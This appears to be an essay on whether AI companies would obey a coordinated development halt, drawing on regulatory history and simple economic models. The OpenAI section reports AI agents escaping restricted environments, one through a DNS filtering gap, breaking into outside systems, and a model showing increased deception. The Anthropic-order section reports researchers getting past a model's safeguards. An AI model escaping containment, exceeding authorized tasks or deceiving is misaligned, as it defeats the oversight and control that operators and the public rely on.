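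Sacks was right that a company may slow down on its own whenever it likes, but refusing to do so doesn't show that its support for a joint slowdown is insincere. In the two-firm example from the previous section, Northgate does better by racing if it expects Calloway to race, even in the assurance version, where it would gladly stop if Calloway did. Sincere and cynical companies could therefore both refuse Sacks's dare. Seeing whether OpenAI and Anthropic would slow down at the same time would be a better test, but to be sure of doing so they would need some understanding with each other, and a lawsuit now alleges that their September statements already formed an illegal one.

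### A longer wait if everyone waits

In the sequel of November 30, Amodei rejected a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that it can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, he added, "we would stop". Taken literally, this is a promise to stop even if rivals continue. That is hard to reconcile with the argument in the company's own policy that a developer that pauses alone may make the world less safe.

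He then outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader pacing of frontier AI development. The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has set itself.

The gap between these numbers is probably the best available measure of any AI company's willingness to stop if its rivals must stop too. Amodei made both proposals at the same time, for the same kind of restriction, and the wait he would accept if the law bound his rivals is roughly four to six times as long as the one Anthropic accepted alone. Competition may not explain all of the difference. He called the 14 days an experiment and a first small step, so Anthropic could later lengthen the wait on its own. Proposing a longer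 wait for a future law also places no burden on Anthropic until Congress passes one.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, considered the 14 days almost worthless. After the first essay, he had compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises the 50 to 85. Häggström assumes six generations of Claude, over which the waits would add up to 84 days. Even with the delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next pretraining run, the total is far less than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in September.

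Investors did not seem alarmed that Anthropic was slowing down alone. Parekh, citing Reuters, reported that its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors who expected the delay to let rivals take the market would have had a reason to sell. They may just have agreed with Häggström that the restrictions were small.

### What OpenAI stopped, and why

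OpenAI slowed or stopped some of its work several times between August and October 2026. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and would pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

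This only partly tested the framework's promise to halt at the Critical level, because OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI responded with a slowdown and a partial pause, then released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the announcement.

The next stop followed the July incident in which OpenAI's escaped agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 18, ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the incident and the early evidence about Astra had added urgency to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment.

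The improvements soon proved insufficient. On September 20, an agent assigned to retrieve information found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to reach a public chatbot outside its restricted environment. OpenAI announced a second pause on September 25 (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). According to the most detailed account, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its latest generation of models and stopped running them with tools. It said that it would abandon the affected training run and start a new one, and that it might pause again. ChatGPT and the company's other products stayed available.

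Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company was resuming training. OpenAI had built offline training environments and set its strongest models to look for ways out of them.

On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

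These decisions count against the simple claim that competition prevents any company from stopping alone. OpenAI stopped while Anthropic, Google and Meta were free to continue, and it made none of the pauses conditional on theirs. In terms of the two-firm example, however, OpenAI's payoff from continuing had fallen, whatever its rivals did, because an escaped agent can bring lawsuits, angry customers and government intervention. The pauses don't show that OpenAI would also stop alone for six months because of a danger that had not yet appeared in its own systems.

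Anthropic had a similar experience on a smaller scale. It reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached real systems outside the test environment. 北京商报 reported that the company then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused nonessential training and the setup of some training environments. Its later decision to delay pretraining is somewhat better evidence of willingness to stop alone, because Amodei denied that any specific security incident had caused it. But that delay was also short, and Anthropic was already among the leaders.

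### What rivals did while OpenAI was paused

The September 25 pause could also have shown whether rivals would stop in response. Everyone in the industry knew about it, and it came less than two weeks after the rivals' executives had called for slower development. There is no sign that any rival paused to match it.

The releases that followed looked more like a race. Meta announced its most capable models to date in *Muse Wonder* (2026) on October 12, during OpenAI's pause. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted it as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Also in November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after its pause.

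Companies had probably done much of the training for the October models before Amodei's essay appeared, so releasing them does not show that the September statements were empty. Pacing in Amodei's sense also allows training to continue, so a company could release a new model without contradicting him. Any slowdown that began in September might not have a visible effect until 2027.

The episode was also not a fair test of whether developers would stop if their rivals had to stop too. Only OpenAI had paused, for its own reasons, and it had not invited the others to join. Google could not assume that Meta or Anthropic would stop if it did, and nobody outside OpenAI could be sure how long the pause would last. The episode does show that one leading developer's pause, even a public one, was not enough to start a wider one.

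### Did the calls serve the companies' interests?

Dave Karpf, who has long studied the manifestos of technology executives, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and in particular to letting Amodei set the pace. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and boasting of a possible market of $30 trillion.

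A call for restraint could help with such an offering in two ways. Investors could read a warning that AI agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months as a sign of how powerful the technology is. And if every company slowed down, the leading one might keep its lead.

Yet a slowdown could also make shares harder to sell, since investors pay for expected growth. An Associated Press analysis carried by ABC News counted the planned offerings among the pressures against slowing down. Berkowitz reported that Altman had ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, saying that it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That decision is hard to reconcile with the charge. The charge fits Anthropic more closely, because it went ahead with its offering. But Anthropic announced its 14-day wait and its training delay after its shares had begun trading, when it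 no longer needed to attract buyers for the offering.

The companies may also have a political motive. The essay appeared 52 days before the midterm elections, while members of Congress were demanding action on AI and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. This motive would make the companies' support less admirable, but the support could still be real, because a company that expects to be restricted has good reason to prefer a restriction that also binds its competitors.

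Amodei has answered some of these suspicions. He wrote in his first essay that Anthropic had kept advocating regulation even when critics accused it of hype and regulatory capture, and in his second that the company had at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. His proposed terms for a law are perhaps a better defense. He wrote, in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that states should remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from liability. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite, though a chief executive's essay may differ from what the company's lobbyists seek.

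Mowshowitz supported both of those terms but was less impressed by Anthropic's record. He said the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. He also argued that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to the front to set a good example.

A self-interested company may be just as likely to obey a halt. A leading company that wants to keep its rivals behind it has as much reason to support an order halting everyone as one that fears a disaster. But it also has a reason to seek rules that preserve its lead, which supports Karpf's case for having someone other than Amodei decide the pace.

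## Do firms in other industries comply more readily when their competitors are bound too?

No government has yet ordered every frontier developer to stop at once, so the closest evidence comes from other industries and from experiments. It suggests that many people and firms will follow a costly rule if they believe others are following it too, but that a sizable minority will not. Companies may also challenge an order in court even when it binds their whole industry, as they did ten days after the US government stopped deepwater oil drilling in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010.

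### Polluters who hear about fines

Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, studied whether punishing one polluter changes how others behave. They picked eight penalties that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had announced in the second half of 2000. One went to the vice president of a Denver electroplating firm, who had let metals flow into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings. The researchers telephoned the people responsible for environmental compliance at other facilities in the same industries and states. About 80% of them took part, giving a sample of 233 facilities.

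Only 42% of these managers recognized a description of the case from their own industry, but 89% could recall at least one fine against another company. About 63% said that news of a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. The most common response was only to review existing programs, though 32% of facilities had installed new equipment.

Fear of punishment explains the data poorly. Managers who thought detection and fines were probable were no more likely to have acted than managers who didn't. Managers also knew little about the size of fines. Of those willing to guess the fine in their industry's case, 68% put it at about a tenth of the actual amount.

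Thornton and colleagues concluded that the news instead mostly reminded managers to check their own procedures and reassured firms that had spent money on compliance that competitors could not cheat and get away with it. They cite Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War. Bowles reckoned that 20% of people would obey any regulation, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% (conditional compliers) would go along as long as the government caught the 5%.

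Reassurance is what matters for a halt, and the survey supports it only indirectly. The interviewers never asked managers whether they felt reassured. The researchers inferred it from how disapprovingly managers talked about offenders, and from the 85% who called the penalty in their industry's case reasonable once they knew what it was. But a manager can think a penalty is reasonable without having worried about being undercut. The same laws also bound every firm in the sample, so the survey could not compare firms whose competitors were bound with firms whose competitors were not.

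*Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* gives fear of punishment a larger role. In the study, environmental managers at businesses regulated under the US Clean Water Act made hypothetical choices, which showed that facilities were equally sensitive to the size of a fine and its likelihood. The expected penalty in the two-firm example also depends equally on both. But managers might choose differently in practice, and a facility's own past penalties and its attitude to the environment mattered too.

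### Students who match one another

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured conditional cooperation directly. They put 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or put into a joint project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every group member, including the contributor. Contributing a token therefore left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off and the group as a whole 0.6 tokens better off.

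The game was a prisoner's dilemma with four players. Each student ended with 32 tokens if all four gave everything, and kept 20 if all four gave nothing. If three gave everything and the fourth gave nothing, the fourth ended with 44 and the others with 24.

Each student filled in a table showing how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The researchers then chose one student per group at random and applied that student's table to what the others had actually given, so the answers affected real earnings. The students knew they would play only once, so they had no reason to build a reputation.

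| Type of student | Number out of 44 | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 22 | Gave more when the others gave more |
| Free rider | 13 | Gave nothing, whatever the others gave |
| Hump-shaped | 6 | Roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens, then gave less |
| Other | 3 | Showed no clear pattern, or always gave one token |

If AI companies resembled these students, free riders would threaten a voluntary agreement. With five developers, each with an independent 30% chance of being a free rider, there would be only about a 17% chance that none of them was one.

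Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' contributions exactly, and most of the rest tended to give less. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) attribute the usual decline of cooperation in repeated games to this tendency to give less than others. If everyone gave 90% of what the others gave in the previous round, contributions would fall by almost half in six rounds. A pacing agreement could erode in the same way, because a company can be a little less restrained than its rivals. A halt on large training runs leaves less room for this, because a company has either started such a run or it hasn't.

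Some of these students may also have seemed to cooperate conditionally only because they misunderstood how to earn the most. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play a similar game with computers, which gain nothing from anyone's generosity, and the players divided into much the same types. A company with lawyers and strategists is less likely to make this mistake, so the 50% share is probably an upper estimate for firms that expect no penalty and no loss of reputation.

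### How far this carries over to AI companies

About 70% of the facilities in the survey had fewer than 100 employees. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2005), in *Motivating Management*, interviewed managers in electroplating and chemicals and found that deterrence in any form worried small and medium-sized firms far more than large ones. Many chemical companies with a reputation to protect did more than the law required. Frontier developers are very large and often in the news, so an ordinary fine would probably worry them less than it worried the polluters, and public disgrace might worry them more.

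Frontier developers would also be better informed about violations. More than half of the managers in the survey had not heard about a serious penalty in their own industry, whereas every frontier developer would hear within hours if a competitor had broken a halt. Catching one of five developers cheating would also be much stronger evidence about the other four than catching one electroplater is about hundreds of others.

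However, an AI developer could gain much more by cheating than a polluting factory does. A factory that dumps its waste saves some money, and its law-abiding competitors can survive that for years. A developer that trained secretly during a halt could win a permanent lead, so penalties would reassure its rivals only if the government caught the cheating early.

The survey also took place more than 25 years after American governments began enforcing environmental law seriously. Thornton and colleagues caution that penalties against others may matter more when a program is new. An AI halt would have no record of enforcement in its first months, so the government's handling of the first suspected violation might strongly influence whether the conditional compliers kept to the halt.

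### The drilling moratorium of 2010

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. On May 28, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling there. The moratorium resembles proposed AI halts more closely than most regulation does, because after one company's accident the government stopped the same work at every company for a limited time, until it understood the danger better.

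The lawsuit came mainly from service companies that support offshore oil and gas operations, according to the law firm Jackson Walker (2016). One of them, Hornbeck Offshore, owned a fleet of supply vessels. The opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2010) also lists as plaintiffs the Chouest companies, which built and ran vessels for deepwater work and employed more than 10,000 people. The big oil companies, such as Shell and Chevron, did not join the suit, although a drilling contractor, Ensco, later brought one of its own.

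This division makes economic sense. An oil company whose well is six months late still holds the right to drill it, and its competitors are six months late as well. A company that hires out supply ships earns nothing from idle rigs. It is worse off under an industry-wide stop than under an order against a single oil company, because it has no other customers to turn to. In AI, the companies in that position would include chipmakers such as Nvidia and the firms that build and rent out data centers. The two-firm example leaves out these companies, which are a likely source of lawsuits.

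The oil companies may have had other reasons to stay out of court. They needed the Interior Department's permission for future wells, and it was a bad moment to be seen fighting a safety measure.

On June 22, Judge Martin Feldman granted the service companies a preliminary injunction, which barred the government from enforcing the moratorium until a full trial. American courts can set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary and capricious if the agency did not reason properly in reaching it. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010), the court found no evidence that Salazar had weighed safety against the policy of making leases available for development, or had considered any alternatives. Jenner & Block's *Court Grants Preliminary Injunction Blocking Deepwater Oil Drilling Moratorium* (2010) quotes the judge calling the moratorium "blanket" and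 "generic".

That criticism is a problem for anyone designing an AI halt. Stopping every developer removes the complaint that rivals will pull ahead, but the agency would have to explain why it is stopping companies that have had no accident. An order that exempted careful developers would be easier to defend in court, but the developers it stopped could again complain that rivals will pull ahead. Congress could avoid this particular test by ordering the halt itself, because the arbitrary-and-capricious standard applies to agencies, not statutes.

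The service companies gained little from winning in court. An appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium, but on July 12, less than three weeks after the injunction, Salazar issued a second moratorium. Courthouse News reported that it came with a supposedly fuller explanation, and that offshore drilling companies called it nearly identical to the first. Feldman held the Interior Department in contempt and awarded Hornbeck $530,000 in fees and costs. Winston & Strawn's *Hornbeck Offshore Services Decision* (2013) reported that an appeals court overturned that decision in April 2013 by two votes to one. In the Fifth Circuit's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013), the majority agreed that Interior had immediately taken steps to avoid the injunction's effect, but held that none of those steps violated it. By then the dispute was only about money, because the government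 had lifted the second moratorium in October 2010.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, disputed the science and resisted regulation. But in 1975 it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were a health hazard.

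The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while most of Europe and Japan kept using them. In 1980 the EPA proposed a limit on all American CFC production. DuPont and other producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose it, arguing among other things that limits on the United States alone would shift business to foreign producers and do little to protect the ozone layer. The EPA never adopted the proposed limit.

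In September 1986, the Alliance and then DuPont endorsed international limits. A year later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialized countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. In March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not call for drastic cuts. Later that month, after a large scientific review found that ozone was already declining over much of the Northern Hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

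DuPont thus opposed limits that bound only American firms and accepted limits that also bound its foreign competitors, which looks like conditional compliance. But between 1980 and 1986, scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, and a lawsuit had put pressure on the EPA to regulate CFCs at home. DuPont may have concluded that some limits were coming anyway, in which case international limits were clearly better for it than limits on American firms alone.

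Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont also supported the ban because it expected an advantage over competitors in developing substitutes, which promised higher profits than CFCs. DuPont had largely stopped its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation faded, and resumed it in 1986.

It is hard to choose between these explanations, because DuPont needed its competitors to be bound under either one. Its substitutes cost several times as much as CFCs, so few customers would have bought them while another producer could still supply the old chemicals. If DuPont mainly wanted protection from undercutting, many AI developers might accept a halt that also bound their rivals. If it mainly wanted a market for its substitutes, a developer would also need some comparable source of profit, such as continued sales of the models it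 had already trained.

The ozone case also offers evidence of cheating. Smugglers brought large quantities of CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, once new supplies had become scarce and expensive. Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the exposure. The suspected users were mostly small foam manufacturers, not large companies like DuPont. The illegal production took years to discover, even though anyone with the right instruments can measure the gas in the open air.

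### The 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government's order of June 12, 2026 stopped Anthropic but not its rivals. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. They had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

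Officials first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that they tried for hours on June 12 to get the company to pull the model, but failed. David Sacks, quoted in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had given the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat.

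The order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It was an "is informed" letter, which under export law can impose a license requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The letter barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Because the company could not check its users' nationality, it had cut off everyone's access to both models by about ten o'clock.

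Anthropic had refused a request and obeyed an order on the same day. Its rivals were equally free to continue in both cases, so that cannot explain why it obeyed only the order. This counts against the claim that a developer will obey only if its competitors must stop too. Legal force was enough this time, at least for a company that hoped to have its models back soon.

Anthropic still objected publicly, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws, and that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It therefore used the prospect of an industry-wide stop as an argument against the order, and objected to the standard itself as well as to being singled out.

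On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court to cancel the order. Legion is a small San Jose company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers. It said in its complaint that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic itself did not sue. Asked about the suit, it pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter.

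The company was already fighting the administration in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. It may have held back from suing this time because the talks were going well, or because it had just filed to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, pointed out that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the offering.

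Negotiation worked fairly quickly. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of American organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable returned on July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also rejected more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models. In the same announcement, it asked for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers", which is understandable because it had just been the only company stopped.

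Anthropic's rivals were under no legal restriction throughout. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable cyber capabilities, and an official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. In practice, the rivals did not take full advantage of this freedom. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed, at the administration's request, to temporarily limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government approved. Google's next model had been delayed until July, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Anthropic probably lost less ground during its nineteen days offline than it would have if either rival had made a full release.

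OpenAI's decision may be an example of the effect the pollution researchers were looking for. OpenAI accepted a government request two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market for refusing one. A person familiar with the matter had predicted to Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House." But OpenAI might have agreed anyway, and nobody outside the company can tell.

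### Complying, contesting and evading

| Case | Who had to stop | Complying | Contesting | Evading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | Every deepwater operator in the Gulf | Operators suspended drilling | Service companies sued and won, and the government issued a new order | Little evidence, since rigs are hard to hide |
| CFCs, from 1987 | Producers in every country that joined the treaty | DuPont accepted the limits and then went beyond them | DuPont had fought American-only limits but supported international ones | Smuggling, and years of unreported production |
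| Anthropic's models, June 2026 | One company | Anthropic obeyed within hours | Anthropic objected and negotiated, and a customer sued | Little evidence, since users could see whether the models worked |

The cases are most useful as evidence about legal challenges. The suits over both the drilling moratorium and the order against Anthropic came mainly from businesses that depended on the work the government had stopped. If binding everyone reliably kept companies out of court, the moratorium should have drawn little litigation, and Anthropic should have been the one to challenge the order against it. A government that halted AI training should therefore expect suits from suppliers and customers even if every developer accepted the order.

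Only DuPont faced both a limit that bound its competitors and one that did not. Its two responses came six years apart, and the ozone hole was discovered in between, so the difference between them may not be due to whether competitors were bound. The drillers and Anthropic obeyed, but each faced only one kind of order, so nobody knows whether they would have behaved differently under the other. Both orders were also short. Anthropic lost 19 days and no training time, which is weak evidence of how it would respond to a six-month stop to its research while rivals carried on.

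The evidence is thinnest on evasion, which is probably where an AI halt is most vulnerable. A training run inside a company's own data center is harder to watch than a rig or a public chatbot. The CFC case is the closest comparison. Firms cheated there, which is not encouraging, but they were small and had little reputation to lose.

Three cases from different decades, under different laws, cannot show how often firms behave in any of these ways. People also remember these cases because something dramatic happened, which may make lawsuits look more common than they are. The cases can still rule out some simple claims, such as that a company will never obey an order that leaves its rivals free. The evidence that a company is more willing to stop when everyone is bound comes mainly from DuPont's change of mind and from 22 students in Zurich.

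## Which developers would gain and which would lose if all were frozen at once?

An order that stops every developer on the same day leaves them in different positions. One has the best model and the most customers, another may be about to overtake it, and a third has not sold anything yet. Whether a developer welcomes the order depends on how much it can earn from its existing models compared with what it expects to gain by continuing.

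### A leader and a follower

Suppose Northgate is ahead of Calloway. If the government freezes development, both keep selling their existing models, and Northgate earns 60 and Calloway 40. If they keep racing, each spends 30 on research. Neither knows which will end up with the better model, so each expects to earn half of the industry's total revenue, R, and to net R/2 − 30.

Calloway prefers the freeze if R/2 − 30 is less than 40, which means R is below 140. Northgate has 60 rather than 40, so it prefers the freeze if R is below 180.

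| Total revenue if the race continues (R) | Northgate (leader) | Calloway (follower) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 140 | Prefers the freeze | Prefers the freeze |
| 140 to 180 | Prefers the freeze | Prefers to race |
| Above 180 | Prefers to race | Prefers to race |

Between 140 and 180, Northgate, the leader, welcomes the halt and Calloway, the follower, resists it. The halt stops the same work at both developers, but it protects Northgate's lead and takes away Calloway's chance to catch up. Above 180, Northgate values growth more than its lead.

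The closer the two firms are, the narrower the range of R over which they disagree. If they earned 54 and 46 under a freeze, they would disagree only when R was between 152 and 168.

For the leader to be the more likely supporter of a freeze, it must also expect to lose ground by racing. If Northgate expected to keep 60% of the revenue, it would prefer the freeze only when R was below 150, while Calloway would prefer it up to 175. Northgate becomes the more likely opponent once it expects to keep a little over 56%.

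The example leaves out the danger of a disaster, which would make both firms readier to stop.

### Other income, investors and computing capacity

Having another business doesn't necessarily make a company keener on a freeze. Google earns advertising income whether or not it trains a new model, so that income adds the same amount to its payoff from racing as to its payoff from freezing. The income does let Google sit out a longer freeze, but another business changes a company's preference only if racing affects that business. If Calloway expected racing to cost it 20 in lost advertising, it would accept the freeze at any R up to 180, as Northgate does.

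Google's parent company, Alphabet, also has billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic, a rival developer, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

A developer that depends on investment is more exposed. Its investors are paying for future growth, and a freeze gives them a reason to stop while the company still has to pay for staff and servers. Anthropic no longer fits this description very well. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the company's share-offering filing, counts $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Shareholders who disliked a freeze would also struggle to make Anthropic fight it, because a company owned by the founders gets 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

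Computing capacity may divide the developers more sharply than money does. A freeze on training releases machines for other work. A developer with more customers than it can serve can use them immediately, while one with too few customers keeps paying for idle machines. Suppose Northgate earns an extra 10 from its released machines and Calloway owes 20 for idle ones. Northgate would then prefer the freeze up to an R of 200, and Calloway only up to 100.

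Anthropic looked more like Northgate in 2026. According to Particle News' *Anthropic Files Confidential S-1 as It Eyes a Possible IPO*, customer demand was straining the company's supply of computing power, so it rented a large data center tied to Musk's operations. Musk is therefore both a competitor who might want to catch up and a landlord who wants tenants. Landlords would lose from a long freeze because computing power no longer used for training would compete with theirs and push rents down, though existing contracts would protect them for a while.

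Start-ups could also gain or lose, depending on what they build. One that hopes to build its own frontier model has little to sell in the meantime, so a freeze would take away its main opportunity and give it almost nothing in return. One that builds products on other companies' models might welcome a freeze, since no new model release could make its product obsolete.

### How a rule can raise profits

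Firms sometimes profit from rules that restrict them. In 1975, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock used this to explain why polluters prefer quotas to taxes. Suppose ten firms each sell 10 units at a price of 10, which just covers their costs. A quota limits each firm to 8 units, and the shortage pushes the price up to 13. If costs per unit stay the same, each firm now makes a profit of 24. A tax of 3 per unit could reduce sales just as much, but the government would collect that 24 from each firm.

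The quota is profitable for firms only if customers will accept the higher price and newcomers, who would bring it down again, cannot enter. Yohe, in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, summarizes the political side of the argument, which is that the regulated firms prefer quotas and have the means to press politicians for them. Buchanan and Tullock also tried to show that, of two people who consumed the same amount of a good but differed in their sensitivity to its price, one would prefer equal quotas to a tax and the other would not. Main and Baird (1976), in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, called the supporting analysis incorrect.

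Maloney and McCormick (1982) argue in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* that a rule can raise every firm's costs and still leave some firms richer, if the market price rises by more than their own costs do. For that to happen, either something must keep newcomers out or some firms must be able to comply more cheaply than others.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a dominant firm gains from a measure that burdens its smaller competitors. The measure pays if, at the dominant firm's existing output, it raises the price the firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's average cost. With total demand otherwise unchanged, their condition implies that

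price rise = c × (1 − s)b / [(1 − s)b + a],

where c is the increase in the smaller firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) and s is the dominant firm's market share. A 1% rise in price reduces total demand by a% and increases the smaller firms' supply by b%. If s is one half, a is 1 and b is 2, a rule that costs the smaller firms 10 per unit raises the price by 5. The dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than 5. With 90% of the market, it could raise the price by less than 2, because competitors that small hardly affect the price.

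Salop and Scheffman add that this can work without driving the rivals out of business, and that a mandatory product standard may exclude them while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Even a rule that raises everyone's costs equally can increase the industry's profits, but only if newcomers are kept out, customers are not very sensitive to price, and marginal costs rise by more than average costs.

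A halt on development differs from all these cases because it limits improvement but lets companies sell as much as they like of what they already have. The companies would benefit by saving money on research and by not facing better, cheaper new models from rivals. As with a quota, they would benefit less if newcomers were exempt or if foreign developers outside the order kept improving their models.

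### The entrenchment charge

Critics say the leading labs want rules that would entrench them. David Sacks has pressed this charge most persistently. In response to Amodei's November essay, he objected that audits and similar requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He thought such requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. He would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

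Fixed costs support his argument. If compliance cost every covered developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.06% of its present revenue on it, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would spend half. Environmental rules may be a precedent. A 1983 article in the magazine Regulation compared manufacturing industries and challenged the general view that such rules hardly affected the number and size of plants.

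Karpf says that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. If so, the rule would add little to Anthropic's own costs, and Salop and Scheffman would expect a dominant firm to gain in that situation.

All this concerns safety rules that let development continue. Under a halt, the leaders would lose much more, because they would lose the growth that new models bring. You and Bye (2026) calculated in *An update on AI’s most important number* that the combined revenue run rate (recent revenue converted to an annual figure) of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. A scoreboard that Parekh published in late November put Anthropic at $81 billion and OpenAI at about $70 billion, for a total of about $151 billion, 44% more than in August.

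At this rate, revenue would roughly double in six months. If current revenue is 100, R would be about 207, well above the point at which even the leader prefers to race. On these numbers, both companies should oppose a six-month freeze.

But some of that growth would happen anyway, as more customers took up existing models. If half of it did, and the two companies kept their present shares of revenue, Anthropic would earn about 82 during the freeze and OpenAI about 71. If each instead spent 30 on racing, as in the example, and expected half of R, it would net about 74. Anthropic would then gain from the freeze and OpenAI would lose slightly. Who gains therefore depends on how much of the growth comes from new models, which nobody outside the companies can measure well.

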